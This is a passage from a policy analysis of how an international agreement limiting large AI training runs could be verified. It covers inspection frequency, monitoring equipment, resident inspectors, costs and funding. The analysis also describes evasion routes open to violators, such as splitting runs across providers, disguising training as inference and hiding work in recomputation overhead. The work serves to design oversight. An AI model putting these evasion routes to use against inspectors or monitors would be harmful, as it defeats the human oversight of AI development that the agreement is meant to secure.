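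Training with such rare exchanges works at small scale. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents. The run used roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,700 of the limit in the example. It is less certain whether the method loses much quality or efficiency in a frontier run, so a violator today would probably prefer to use a few large providers in turn. Scattering the training also leaves the total number of H100-days unchanged, and inspectors could still find that total by combining provider records if they could link the customers.

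### Know-your-customer rules in late 2026

Know-your-customer rules require a company to verify who its customers are. The American rules for rented AI chips are meant to stop China from getting computing capacity, not to find large training runs.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent significant capacity to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly. This makes shell companies riskier to use but still relies on the provider to detect them. The rule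 exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. This would be very strict as a limit on training, since 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

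Two measures from earlier in the year cover purchases. In January, the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for selling certain chips to China. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. In May, the Commerce Department confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China also need a license, according to CM Trade Law (2026).

Congress has considered going further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

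An American developer that split a threshold run among three American providers would not trigger the November rule, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. An AI agreement would need to cover customers of every nationality and add up each customer's use across providers. The ownership checks that data centers are now setting up for Chinese customers could be a practical starting point.

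## How often AI data centers would need a visit

Inspectors have to return before the evidence disappears, whether they rely on chips, a provider's records or a developer's logs. If a violation lasts *d* days and its traces remain for another *r* days, inspectors can find evidence of it for *d* + *r* days. If visits are *T* days apart, on dates the operator can't foresee, the chance that one falls within that period is (*d* + *r*)/*T*, or 100% if *T* is no longer than *d* + *r*.

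### How long different violations take

**A threshold run.** If the limit is again 10^26 operations, a run that reaches it takes about 2.9 million H100-days at the rate assumed earlier. The table shows the chance that a single yearly visit finds evidence of such a run, assuming inspectors recognize any evidence that exists.

| H100-equivalents used | Length of run | No traces afterward | Traces last 30 days | Traces last 90 days | Traces last a year |
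|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 79% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 8% | 16% | 33% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 0.8% | 9% | 25% | 100% |

Inspectors would have to visit a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents every 29 days, and a site with a million every three days, to be sure of arriving during a run. A yearly visit to a large site is therefore useful only if inspectors can check records that survive from one visit to the next. Even then, they would discover a run about six months after it ended, on average, and the developer could have copied and used the model by then. The acceptable delay is a political choice, as it was when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set its timeliness goals.

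**Moving chips to a hidden site.** A count can reveal missing chips until the operator replaces them, so the deadline for counting depends on how soon the chips could complete a run elsewhere. If moving and installing them takes a month, 10,000 H100s could complete a run about 320 days after they left, and 100,000 could do so after 59 days. A yearly count would come early enough only if the violator took fewer than about 8,600 chips, and a quarterly count only if the violator took fewer than about 47,000. These limits apply to the total taken from all sites, so a violator could not avoid them by taking a few thousand chips from each of ten buildings.

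A large data center takes perhaps one to two years to build, and the work is visible from above, so inspectors should be able to detect it with a few satellite images a year and could visit before the operator switches the site on. Filling a finished building with hardware is much faster, as at Huawei's Horinger campus, so a declaration can be badly out of date within three months.

### What the published designs propose

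Most published designs leave the interval between routine visits open.

| Design | Purpose of visits | Timing | Between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Check a random sample of declared chips, and the network equipment | "Regular" and random, with no interval | Cameras and controls at the exits, if visits alone are too rare |
| Draft agreement by four MIRI researchers | Verify how the chips are used | Continuous | Inspectors, cameras, meters and declared workloads |
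| Baker and colleagues | Check equipment for tampering | "Periodically, at a chosen frequency" | Security features in chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Follow up anomalies and requests, and visit the most important sites | No interval | Data on power, chip exports and cloud use |

The draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the most figures. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, so that inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an operator could not explain missing chips by claiming they had been scrapped. Inspectors would need to be able to reach every site within a maximum time, for example 12 hours, from an airport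 with scheduled international flights.

The drafters want continuous on-site verification because current technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring. Their limit, 10^24 operations, is also only a hundredth of the one assumed here. By their estimate, 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than three hours and 1,000 in about 12 days. (They assume lower-precision arithmetic and 50% use, which makes each chip about 2.5 times as fast as in the table above.) Periodic visits could not be frequent enough for that limit, but an agreement with a higher one could make more use of them, at least at smaller sites.

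The draft agreement also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, must approve each one by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would avoid this problem.

Baker and colleagues leave the frequency of visits open partly because it depends on the equipment. If a monitoring device only shows signs of tampering, inspectors have to visit to check for them, while a device that nobody can tamper with needs no such visits. They also point out that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. Beyond a certain point, more visits to declared sites add little if the search for undeclared ones is weak.

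### Periodic visits

A visit meant to cover the whole period since the last one could work like this:

1. The operator logs every large job as it runs, in a form that nobody can alter later without leaving a sign.
2. The inspectorate draws the date by lot and tells the operator a day in advance.
3. On arrival, inspectors stop all movement of equipment and check a random sample of the chips.
4. They pick parts of the logged work at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trust.
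5. They add up the chip-hours in the log and ask the operator to account for the rest.

The short notice does little harm if the log is secure. An operator can stop a run within minutes but can't remove its log entries without leaving a gap, which would itself be evidence.

The fifth step is inexact because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that officially takes 10^25 operations while the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could use this discrepancy to hide other work, so inspectors would need to know how much repetition was normal for each job.

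Inspectors could begin counting chips almost at once, but it would be much longer before they could check records. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a computer trusted by both sides would take one to six years to develop. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centers and a shared data center that both sides had inspected.

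The five-year estimate is deliberately cautious. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that the rules must cover even secret military work. An agreement limited to large commercial sites might be verifiable sooner.

Until the logs are trustworthy, a periodic visit is a good check on the number of chips and a poor one on their use.

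### Continuous monitoring

Under continuous monitoring, inspectors visit to install the equipment, test it and investigate alarms. They first put seals and cameras on the racks, and meters on the power supply and network. The operator then runs its usual approved work while inspectors look at the code and record the power use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart call this record a signature. Inspectors need to see the code again only if the readings depart from the signature or the operator changes its work substantially.

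Without such a baseline, readings are easy to fake. A state could make training resemble inference by slowing it by 20%, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily tolerate that delay. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators that disguise their work.

False alarms are the other difficulty. With 200 sites, the equipment would produce 73,000 daily readings a year. If 5% of the readings from honest sites raised an alarm, inspectors would face about 3,650 false alarms a year. A rate of 0.1% would reduce that to about 73. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings mistake other computing for AI training, so it is unclear whether a rate that low is achievable.

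Faults also need a quick response. If the cameras and meters failed at a site with a million H100-equivalents, the operator could complete a whole training run within three days. An inspectorate would therefore need spare equipment and staff close enough to arrive within a day. This is a good reason to make the draft agreement's 12-hour example a firm rule.

**Limiting the network** would make monitoring easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This works because training needs far more communication than inference. In ordinary training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, each group would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes of updates per second, while the input text for inference would take only about 85 kilobytes per second.

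Developers can reduce the training traffic by compressing the updates and exchanging them less often. Allowing for a 10,000-fold reduction, Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of one megabit per second, which would still make training about 100 times slower. A run that took 29 days on 100,000 chips would then take about eight years, so inspectors visiting once a year could find it under way even if no records survived.

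The limit has several drawbacks. Loading a model of that size would take about 75 days, so operators would need a switch that occasionally restored full speed, such as once every 48 hours. A violator could exchange updates at those times, but only about once every 28,000 training steps, and the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went no higher than 500 steps between updates. The limit might also be too tight for images and video. The main drawback is that it would prevent large training runs that the agreement allows, so it suits sites that only do inference.

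Ansari rates providers' billing records and rough power monitoring as usable now. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected network limits to take one or two years to prepare. They thought making sensors for every advanced chip could take up to a couple of years, but there were only a few million such chips then. There are now about 20 million, so making the sensors would probably take longer unless inspectors monitored only the largest sites.

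Baker and colleagues describe a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined to run safety tests using confidential computing. This chip feature lets two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data. The trial shows that companies and a government can cooperate in this way, but it involved willing partners and tested a model rather than a data center. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could hack current versions of the chip feature.

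### Resident inspectors

Resident inspectors are stationed at a site permanently, so they can test the equipment at any hour, watch deliveries and notice changes that a visiting team would miss. American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, but the draft agreement gives two American precedents that are closer to a working data center. The US nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and US meat plants may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site.

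The drafters would also give inspectors at the site the power to stop work. Before any training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors would have to check that the training code used only approved methods and give written permission. The inspectors could not take away storage devices or data.

Resident inspectors would learn little about what the chips are doing just by being on site, and two people working ordinary hours would leave long gaps. Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 47 hours, less than a weekend. Staffing each post around the clock would take roughly five people, so resident inspectors make most sense as a supplement to cameras and meters.

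Inspectors on long postings pose the same risks of capture and spying as auditors inside companies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see sensitive code could live on site and have limited contact with their home country. That would protect secrets but might make it hard to recruit good inspectors.

This arrangement needs no new technology, so it could begin as soon as governments agreed. METR's small team inside Anthropic is a partial trial, though the company invited the team and can end the trial. Agreement between governments would be much harder to get, especially since all five listed sites with more than 750,000 H100-equivalents are in the United States. China would have resident inspectors in America without having to accept any at home. One solution is to let each country choose at least one site in the other for resident inspectors, whatever the site's size.

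### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below uses the same 200 hypothetical sites as before and assumes that each has at least 8,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites get no routine visits because they would take more than a year to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

| H100-equivalents | Sites | Time for a run | Between visits | Visits per site per year | Notice | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
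| 750,000 or more | 5 | Under 4 days | Residents, cameras, seals, meters and logs | 1 on a fixed date, 3 at random | 24 hours for random visits | 20 |
| 100,000 to 750,000 | 45 | 4 to 29 days | Cameras, seals, meters and logs | 1 on a fixed date, 3 at random | 24 hours for random visits | 180 |
| 8,000 to 100,000 | 150 | 29 days to a year | Power meters and logs | 1 on a random date | 24 hours | 150 |

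The total is 350 visits a year, an average of 1.75 per site. Operators could not foresee the dates of 300 of them, or 86%. The fixed-date visit is for a thorough chip count, which does not depend on surprise. Sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents average three random visits a year because each has a 25% chance of one every month, regardless of earlier visits. This avoids the safe period that a fixed quota creates in Dresher's game. Outside teams also visit the largest sites to check the residents' work.

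At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a month-long run would have about a 25% chance of a random visit during the run. If the logs were kept for 90 days afterward, the chance of a visit before they were deleted would rise to 68%. If they were kept for a year, the yearly count would always take place before they were deleted. The smaller sites need to keep logs for two years, because visits in January of one year and December of the next would be almost two years apart.

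The next table shows how the schedule would change under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Visits per year | Sites with residents |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 350 | 5 |
| Slow networks between groups of chips at every site | About 200 | 0 |
| Chips work 2.5 times as fast | About 500 | About 20 |
| Twice as many sites of each size | 700 | 10 |
| Limit of 10^25 operations | At least 800 | At least 50 |
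| No trustworthy records | About 2,700 | 5 |

The third row assumes that 50 of the smaller sites have more than 40,000 H100-equivalents and that 20 sites have more than 300,000. The last row is the number of visits needed for someone to arrive during every possible run at the 195 sites without resident inspectors, plus 20 visits to the other five. This row assumes typical sizes of 300,000 H100-equivalents for the middle group and 50,000 for the smallest.

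The number of visits depends most on how reliable the records are. Without reliable records, inspectors would need nearly eight times as many visits and would still have to recognize training when they saw it. Extra visits are a very expensive substitute for secure logs, which is a reason to develop the logs before hiring hundreds of inspectors.

Members may want to lower the limit on training as algorithms improve, and a tenfold reduction would more than double the number of visits. It would also bring many sites with fewer than 8,000 H100-equivalents under inspection, which the 800 visits do not include. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, while the 1997 rules for chemical inspections are still largely in use. An agreement could adapt automatically if it defined the groups by how long a site would need for a prohibited run instead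 of by its number of chips. A site would then get resident inspectors whenever that time fell below four days, without a new negotiation.

The first year would require more visits than the table shows, because inspectors would have to confirm every state's opening declaration. The draft agreement gives states 120 days to locate and register their chips. If inspectors visited all 200 sites in that time, they would make about 50 visits a month, compared with 29 a month afterward. They could start with the largest sites, which can complete a run soonest and are the easiest to find.

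## What an AI inspectorate would cost

A schedule of 350 visits a year would be two-thirds larger than the OPCW's program of 210 industry inspections for 2026. The OPCW publishes its budget, which is a good starting point for a rough cost estimate.

### What existing inspectorates spend

The OPCW's members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026. Verification gets €33.2 million, and most of the rest goes to administration and international cooperation. Dividing the verification budget by 210 industry inspections gives about €158,000 per inspection. This is an upper bound on the direct cost, because the same budget also pays for inspectors' work on chemical weapons. Industry inspections took up 63% of inspector-days in 2024. If they use the same share of the verification budget, each one costs about €100,000.

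Cost per inspector-day is more useful for planning because visits differ in size. If OPCW inspectors worked as many days in 2026 as in 2024 (3,530), verification would cost about €9,400 per inspector-day and the whole organization about €23,500. A new inspectorate would need its own headquarters, lawyers and accountants, so the higher figure is the better guide to its total cost.

The IAEA's regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. That is about €10,700 for each of the 14,000 or so days its inspectors spent at nuclear sites in 2023, close to the OPCW's cost per inspector day when only verification spending is counted. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, so each spent about 50 days a year at nuclear sites. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, which works out to 35 days each. Inspectors spend the rest of the year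 on travel, training, preparation and reports.

An extra inspection costs much less than the average one. The OPCW's preliminary budget for 2027 adds 31 industry inspections to the 2026 total but less than €1 million to verification spending, or about €31,000 per added inspection. The true figure could be higher if the OPCW expects to spend less on other verification work. Still, multiplying the average cost of an inspection by the number of inspections probably overstates the cost of a very large program.

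### Staff and money for different schedules

Suppose an inspectorate sends six people to each data center for three days, or 18 inspector-days per visit. Four of the inspectors can check about 300 chips in that time, while the other two go through the operator's records. The table applies the OPCW's ratios to the 75 sites on Epoch AI's list in August 2026 and to the 350-visit schedule for 200 sites.

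| Schedule | Visits per year | Inspector-days | Inspectors | Verification cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 sites, yearly | 75 | 1,350 | 40 | €13 million | €32 million |
| 75 sites, quarterly | 300 | 5,400 | 150 | €51 million | €127 million |
| 75 sites, monthly | 900 | 16,200 | 460 | €152 million | €381 million |
| 200 sites, by size | 350 | 6,300 | 180 | €59 million | €148 million |

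The OPCW used 2,223 inspector-days for all its industry inspections in 2024. Visiting 75 data centers once a year would take about 60% of that total, and visiting them monthly would take more than seven times that total. If AI inspectors spent 50 days a year on site, as IAEA inspectors do, the 350-visit schedule would need about 125 inspectors instead of 180.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the 350-visit schedule.

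| Change | Inspectors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | €148 million |
| Ten people per visit instead of six | 300 | €247 million |
| Twice as many sites | 360 | €296 million |
| Every inspector earns $500,000 a year | 180 | €213 million |
| No trustworthy records, so 2,700 visits | 1,380 | €1.1 billion |

Even very high pay adds less to the cost than doubling the number of sites. Unreliable records would cost far more than either.

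### Recruiting people who could earn far more

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They note that arms control usually recruits from fields with few private employers, whereas an AI inspectorate would compete with AI companies for the same people. International officials usually pay no income tax on their salaries, but this closes only a small part of the gap.

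Most of the inspectors would not need to be machine learning engineers, because counting chips and examining seals takes the skills of a good hardware technician. If only the two people on each team who check records have to be specialists, the inspectorate needs about 60 specialists. Raising their pay from $105,000, the middle of the current range, to $500,000 would cost about €22 million a year at $1.10 to the euro. Matching the top salaries of $3 million would cost about €160 million a year.

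The lower of these sums is affordable, but members might still refuse to pay it. The OPCW (2026) keeps its director-general's pay in line with other agency heads in the United Nations system, and cites a gross salary of $298,001 for the head of the UN Development Programme. If an AI inspectorate did the same, a specialist on $500,000 would earn far more than its head. Governments that pay their own officials much less may find such a salary hard to approve.

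Tenure limits, like pay, can make an inspectorate hard to staff. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives experienced people away. With 180 inspectors, a seven-year limit would mean hiring at least 26 every year. If each needed a year of training, that would take up a seventh of their service. The OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*, a notice with a closing date in May 2026, shows that the organization had to re-advertise one of its most senior posts. The notice gives no reason, so it's weak evidence that pay or tenure was the cause.

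There is a case for limiting how long inspectors serve, since a limit brings in new people and reduces the risk of capture. It would do less harm among AI specialists, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly and who might prefer to come for only two or three years anyway. Team leaders and hardware inspectors get better with practice, so an AI inspectorate could reasonably let them stay longer and rotate them among companies instead.

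**Secondment** would let the inspectorate borrow specialists whose employers still pay them. If the employer is an AI company, this repeats the mistake Gujarat made when it let factories pay their own auditors. If the employer is a government, the country being inspected may suspect the inspector of spying. The UN mission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on staff lent by governments, and its successor put inspectors on the UN payroll. Universities and national research institutes would be safer sources of staff, though they also struggle to keep such specialists.

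**Limits on later employment** would reduce the risk that inspectors go easy on companies they hope to join, or tell a new employer how its rivals work. The inspectorate could ban inspectors from joining these companies for a year after they leave. It should pay them during that year, because an unpaid ban would put off good candidates. If nine of the 60 specialists left each year and received $500,000 each, this would cost about €4 million a year, which is worth paying to keep inspectors independent.

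AI agents could reduce the number of specialists an inspectorate needs by reading job logs and flagging odd entries for a person to check. But the best models belong to companies under inspection, and an inspectorate could hardly trust a company's model to find its owner's violations. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, or have models from several rival companies read the same logs.

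### What the visits leave out

The OPCW's costs include some laboratory work, analysis and security, but an AI inspectorate would need more of each. The next table adds these items to the 350-visit schedule. The quantities and prices after the first line are assumptions chosen to show which items matter most.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and headquarters | 350 visits at OPCW ratios | €148 million |
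| Resident inspectors | 50 people at €250,000, enough for two posts around the clock at each of five sites | €13 million |
| Higher pay for specialists | 60 people at $500,000 | €22 million |
| Cameras, seals and meters | €2 million at each of the 50 largest sites, replaced every five years | €20 million |
| Computers for re-running logged work | 1,000 H100s at $2 per hour | €16 million |
| More analysts | 50 people at €200,000, to study satellite images, chip sales and power records | €10 million |
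| More security | 10% of the cost of visits | €15 million |
| All | | €244 million |

The estimated cost is about three times the OPCW's whole budget. If the estimate is wrong by up to a factor of two, the true cost is between about €120 million and €490 million.

Equipment is the most uncertain item. The €20 million would pay for devices that monitor a building or its main cables. Requiring a sensor on each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would add about €180 million a year, if each sensor cost $50 and lasted five years. That would be more than the cost of all the visits, so members should find out whether cheaper building-level devices work well enough.

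Security may also cost more than the estimate in the table. The OPCW set aside about €1.8 million in 2026 for a fund that covers cybersecurity and the protection of its premises, partly because demonstrators forced their way into its headquarters in December 2021. An AI inspectorate would hold records of how rival companies train their models, and intelligence services would try hard to steal them. It would be unwise to save money on security, because a serious leak could lead members to stop cooperating.

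### The cost compared with the data centers

Epoch AI (2025) estimated that an AI data center typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. At that price, the 99 sites on its current list, with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, cost at least $455 billion, and probably more because cooling and other equipment also draw power. Spread over five years, that is $91 billion a year. The inspectorate's €244 million (about $268 million) is 0.3% of that annual figure and would pay for about nine megawatts of new capacity.

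The comparison shows that the industry could afford inspections, and that a budget several times larger would still be small beside its other costs. It doesn't measure whether the inspections would work. The case for an inspectorate has to depend on what it would detect and what would happen after a detection, because even a cheap system would waste money if it detected nothing, while an expensive one could be worth its price if it prevented a catastrophe.

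The comparison also leaves out what a visit costs the operator. At $2 per H100-hour, stopping a site with 100,000 H100s for three days would cost $14.4 million, about 30 times the inspectorate's own cost for the visit. Stopping only 1% of the chips would cost $144,000. Companies would therefore have much more reason to object to interruptions than to fees. Paying for larger teams, or for equipment that can check a chip while it is running, may save more money than it costs.

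### Who should pay

Member states could fund an AI inspectorate through assessed contributions, as they do the OPCW. The OPCW's conference sets each member's share, and these contributions cover €80.0 million of the 2026 budget. This spreads the cost widely and gives every member a stake, but an inspectorate has little power over a large member that pays late.

The OPCW had this problem well before 2026. In November 2025, 32 members were behind on their contributions. Money that arrives too late for the year's work becomes part of a surplus, and members decide later how to use it. For example, the conference did not allocate the 2023 surplus of €3.4 million until November 2025, and half of it went to the security fund. A late payment therefore doesn't necessarily pay for the inspections that were missed without it.

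A reserve can cover short delays in payment. In June 2024 the OPCW's reserve was full at €8.1 million, enough for less than two months of operations, according to the OPCW's *Statement at the 56th Session of the Advisory Body* (2024). The OPCW had last needed the reserve in 2022, but by October 2026 it had used it up. By mid-November, the United States had paid only about a fifth of the $17 million it owed for the year, according to *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, an opinion article by Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz in The Jerusalem Post. The unpaid balance, about €12 million, was one and a half times the full reserve.

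Members other than the United States also paid late, and they seem to account for about 40% of the shortfall of nearly €21 million that Deutsch reported.

The effects go beyond the pause in operations that the OPCW planned for December. In July, its financial advisory body had warned that the OPCW might have to cancel or postpone inspections. Stricker and Koblentz report that the body called this an "unprecedented circumstance". In late November the director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless the arrears arrived very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warns that the halt in American funding endangers efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

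The treaty gives the OPCW only a weak remedy for unpaid contributions. A member loses its vote once its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so a government can withhold most of one year's payment and keep its vote. Voluntary gifts help only a little. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank lists a November announcement of more than €800,000 from Denmark, about 4% of the shortfall.

Dependence on one payer could be worse for an AI inspectorate. If members' shares followed computing capacity, the United States would pay 72% of the budget and could stop inspections everywhere, including in its own data centers, by not paying. A U.S. share of about a fifth, as at the OPCW, would limit the damage. With that share, the reserve should be at least the largest member's yearly contribution, or about €49 million. The agreement should also require the inspectorate, if it has to make cuts, to cut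 visits to members in arrears last, so that no government can escape inspection by withholding money.

**Host states.** Under the CWC, states reimburse some of the cost of verifying their chemical weapons and former production facilities. The OPCW expected only about €248,000 from these reimbursements in 2026, and some states were behind on them too. Charging hosts seems fair when they created the problem, but with AI, Malaysia or Norway would be paying for inspections of chips that mainly serve foreign companies. Hosts that paid for each visit would also have a reason to argue for fewer visits.

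A levy on operators could cover the inspectorate's annual cost of $268 million. Spread across the world's roughly 32 million H100-equivalents, the levy would be about $8.40 per unit per year, roughly the revenue from renting out an H100 for four hours at $2 an hour. SpaceXAI would pay about $12 million a year for Colossus 2, and Huawei about $700,000 for its Horinger campus. The US nuclear regulator already recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it oversees.

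If companies fund their own inspectors, the inspectors' independence depends on who controls the money. A mandatory levy on every operator, paid into a fund that no operator controlled, would resemble the central fund that paid for Gujarat's more honest audits. Companies could still lobby their governments to keep the rate low.

A levy would still depend on governments, which would have to pass the law and could stop the money from leaving the country. But payment would be more regular, because companies would owe it automatically and no legislature would have to vote for it each year. Collecting the levy from chipmakers at the time of sale would be simpler, at about $42 for a chip equivalent to one H100 that lasts five years. Most new chips could be covered by collecting from a handful of sellers, though someone would have to bill the owners of chips already in use.

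A levy on declared operators, collected a year in advance, is probably the best main source of money. Assessed contributions from states could pay for the headquarters and for the search for undeclared sites, which have no declared operator to charge. With two sources, the inspectorate could keep some teams working if either failed.
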